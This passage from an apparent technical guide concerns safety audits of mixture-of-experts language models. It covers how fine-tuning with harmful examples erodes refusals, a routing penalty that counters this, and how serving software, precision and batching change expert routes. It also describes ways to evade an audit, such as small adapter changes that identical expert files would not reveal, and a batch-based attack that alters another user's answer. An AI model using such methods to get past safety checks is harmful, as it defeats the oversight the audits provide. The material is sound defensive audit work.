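OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were each fine-tuned separately on 5,500 harmless instructions and answers, and on 5,000 examples of an ordinary task mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely both grew during training on either dataset, but much more with the harmful examples. An operator can therefore invalidate a safety audit by fine-tuning on harmless data alone.

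In most of the experiments, fine-tuning changed only small adapters in the attention layers. In OLMoE, these adapters made up 0.015% of the parameters. The routers and experts kept their weights but received different vectors from the attention layers. Checking that the experts' files were identical would not have revealed the change.

Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated, but both rose as training went on, so they would have correlated even if neither affected the other. Better evidence comes from SafeMoE, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

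penalty = average of D[softmax(s_old/τ) ‖ softmax(s_new/τ)],

where s stands for the router's scores and the average covers 100 harmful requests and every layer. The temperature τ controls which experts matter most. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top expert has a probability of 0.64 at τ = 1 and 0.86 at τ = 0.5, so a lower temperature concentrates the penalty on the experts that the router most prefers. To save time, SafeMoE applies the penalty only once per pass through the training data. This lengthened training by about 2%.

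The table shows results for the mixture with 500 harmful examples. The task score measures word overlap with a reference summary for summarisation, and exact matches for database queries. Harmful answers are the percentage of JailbreakBench benchmark requests that received an unsafe reply.

| Model and task | Task score: original / fine-tuned / SafeMoE | Harmful answers: original / fine-tuned / SafeMoE |
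|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 31.8 / 49.3 / 48.9 | 0 / 62 / 5 |
| OLMoE, queries | 43.0 / 58.5 / 59.0 | 0 / 64 / 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 36.6 / 50.4 / 50.6 | 3 / 49 / 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | 38.4 / 70.2 / 69.5 | 3 / 37 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 34.0 / 52.0 / 51.0 | 0 / 70 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries | 29.6 / 70.1 / 69.1 | 0 / 72 / 4 |

The penalty prevented most of the harm and lowered the task score by at most one point. It also worked on five larger models that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples alone. These models gave harmful answers 67–84% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2–8% with SafeMoE. For gpt-oss-20b, the score on a general-knowledge test was 85.4 originally, 77.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 79.6 with SafeMoE, so the penalty recovered only part of the lost ability. OLMoE's 17% on queries is far above its original rate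 of zero, so an operator who uses the penalty still has to test the result.

Drift was largest in the upper layers, and applying the penalty only to the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them. This doesn't establish that routing causes refusals, because training that keeps the routers' scores unchanged must also keep their input vectors similar, and the experts and later layers use those vectors too. The restored-routing check could separate the effect of routing from that of the vectors by forcing the original routes on a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

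### When the deployed model takes different routes

Identical weights can still route the same input differently. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order depends on the software, the processor and sometimes how many requests the system handles at once. The effect is usually small in a dense model, but in an MoE model a tiny difference can reverse a near-tie between two experts, and the changed output can then alter routing in later layers.

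Developers often use one program to train a model and another to serve it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two such programs, SGLang and Megatron, on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares vLLM and Transformers at 6,000 positions in generated text.

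| Study | Model | Routing decisions that differed | Tokens with a difference in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 10% | 94% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE | 15% (3.69 of 24 layers) | 92% |

Most tokens therefore took a different path through the model, but the average effect on the output was small. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the two programs' next-token probabilities at 0.0015 nats, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model. When they recorded the experts that SGLang chose and made Megatron use them, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so different routes caused most of the gap between the MoE and dense models. But tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

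An auditor who downloads the weights and runs them in different software from the deployed model may ablate experts that the deployed model would not have used. Recording the routes in the serving software and replaying them during the audit avoids this problem.

Numerical precision also matters because serving systems often store numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory. *FP8-RL* (2026) reports that using 8-bit numbers in Qwen3-30B-A3B's routers produced the largest mismatch with the 16-bit training program. Keeping only the routers at 16 bits removed much of the mismatch, and raising them to 32 bits helped little more. An auditor should therefore ask about the routers' precision separately from that of the rest of the model.

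Raising the numerical precision of only one of two systems doesn't necessarily make them agree more. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran OLMoE on NVIDIA and AMD processors. With both at 16 bits, the two systems agreed on 99.5% of expert choices in the first layer, but only 34% of long responses were identical. Raising only the AMD side to 32 bits reduced first-layer agreement to 92.9%. With both at 32 bits, 98.4% of the responses were identical. Small differences also accumulate over longer responses. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch between training and serving software grew with response length, and was about 24 times as large with BF16 as with FP16, another 16-bit format that rounds more finely.

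Operators can also reduce the number of experts that run for each token. In the four-expert layer, going from two to one removes expert 2's output and raises expert 1's weight from 0.73 to 1. *SafeStart* reports that running fewer experts can make a model less safe. Most members of the committees identified by CommitteeAudit also changed with this setting. An audit with eight active experts is therefore weak evidence about the same model running four.

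### Requests that share a batch

Serving systems process many users' requests together in a batch. Each token may need only eight experts, but the processor must load every expert that any token in the batch needs. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of a layer's experts and batches of 64 used 95%. According to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), a layer's running time at moderate batch sizes depends mainly on how many different experts it loads.

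Some systems save time by choosing experts for the batch as a whole, so a request's route can depend on which other requests arrive with it. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) tested several such methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which averaged 82.5% on eight benchmarks without them. Under a tight limit on the number of experts, two existing methods scored 37.5% and 43.0%. The paper's own method keeps the experts whose removal would change the layer's output most. With a looser limit, it stayed within 0.4 points of the full model and was 60% faster. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, so the small loss of accuracy is not evidence that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

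*ELDR* (2026) describes a safer way to save time by sending similar requests to the same machine, without changing which experts each token uses. This helps because batches from a single subject used 17–21% fewer experts than mixed batches.

Capacity limits also make requests depend on each other. The limit on the number of tokens an expert can process is usually

C = γ × (tokens in the batch × k) / number of experts.

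For 1,000 tokens in OLMoE, the average load is 125 tokens per expert, and γ = 1.5 sets the limit at 187. Tokens above the limit continue along the residual stream without that expert's output. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMoE's busiest expert could receive more than seven times the average load. At γ = 1.5, that expert would drop nearly 80% of its tokens.

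The rule for choosing which tokens to drop makes a large difference to accuracy. He et al. measured an average of 64.0% without a limit. With a limit of γ = 1.5, average accuracy was 63.1% when each expert kept the tokens with the highest router scores and 55.1% when it kept the earliest tokens. If experts keep the highest-scoring tokens, a token's position in the batch doesn't matter, but other users' tokens can still displace it.

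*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy experiment that other requests in a batch can change a model's answer, and that someone can cause this deliberately. The experiment required adding a capacity limit to Mixtral, which has none by default, and He and colleagues note that many MoE models drop no tokens in use. An auditor should therefore ask whether the deployed system has such a limit. If it does, or if its choice of experts depends on the batch, the auditor can run each important prompt alone and then in many different batches of realistic traffic, and compare the answers.

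### Setting an alarm level

Routing varies between samples even when nothing has changed, so the auditor should set the alarm level from repeated samples of the audited system. For weekly monitoring of 500 conversations, the auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Calculate a reference routing distribution for each layer from part of the audit's traffic.
2. Draw 1,000 samples of 500 whole conversations from the rest. The samples must be as large as those used in monitoring, because smaller ones differ more by chance.
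3. Calculate each sample's divergence from the reference in every layer, and keep the largest value.
4. Set the alarm at the level that 99% of these values stay below.

If the traffic stays the same, this gives about one false alarm every two years. Setting a separate 99% threshold for each of 48 independent layers would give a 38% chance of at least one false alarm each week. Averaging over layers could hide a change in a single layer, since a shift of 0.33 nats in one of 48 layers would raise the average by only 0.007. Such a change can matter. Yoon and colleagues changed two models' results on mathematics competitions by retraining only the last layer's router.

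For fixed prompts, the auditor should collect the repeated samples by running the same prompts on all the machines, software versions and batch sizes that the audit covers. These samples need a separate alarm level because they vary for different reasons.

### Why low drift does not prove unchanged behaviour

A routing alarm can detect only changes that affect routing. For example, Liang and colleagues' repair changed how OLMoE answered disguised requests but barely changed its routes.

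Outputs can also differ when the routes match. Yu and colleagues found that even at positions where both programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers, the log-probabilities of possible next tokens differed about three times as much as in a dense model, with a standard deviation of 0.24 compared with 0.08. They suggest that earlier tokens had taken different routes and that attention carried the effects forward. An auditor who compares routes only at the token where the model starts to refuse or comply could miss such earlier differences.

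High drift doesn't prove that behaviour has changed either. When Fuadi and colleagues raised the precision on the AMD side, OLMoE's routing moved further from the NVIDIA version, but its output probabilities moved slightly closer. The auditor should test behaviour when there is an alarm, and regularly run a small set of safety prompts even when there isn't.

### What to test again after each change

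A routing map takes fewer resources to repeat than any other test. Ablations are needed only for claims about what particular experts do, but a claim that the system is safe always depends on end-to-end tests.

| Change | New routing map | New ablations | End-to-end evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More traffic of a kind already tested | No, reweight the old map | No | No, reweight the old results |
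| New language, subject or input length | Yes, on the new inputs | If the audit's claim about an expert should cover them | Full evaluation on the new inputs |
| Any fine-tuning, including of adapters or routers alone | Yes | Yes, for every expert claim the operator still relies on | Full |
| New software or hardware, same precision | Yes, on fixed prompts | If drift exceeds the alarm level | A sample, then full if routing or answers change |
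| Lower numerical precision | Yes | Yes, for important experts | Full |
| Different number of active experts | Yes | Yes | Full |
| New capacity limit or selection by batch | Yes, in realistic batches | Yes, in realistic batches | Full, in realistic batches |
| Alarm with no known cause | Yes | After the map shows which layers changed | A sample at once, then full if the cause remains unknown |

After fine-tuning, the end-to-end evaluation should come first, because it can stop an unsafe release while the slower ablations wait.

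The auditor can follow this schedule only if the operator reports the changes. The audit should record a fingerprint of the weights, the software version, the processor type, the precision of the routers and experts, the number of active experts, and any capacity or batch rules. The serving system can then compare its current settings with this record each time it starts and alert the auditor if they differ.
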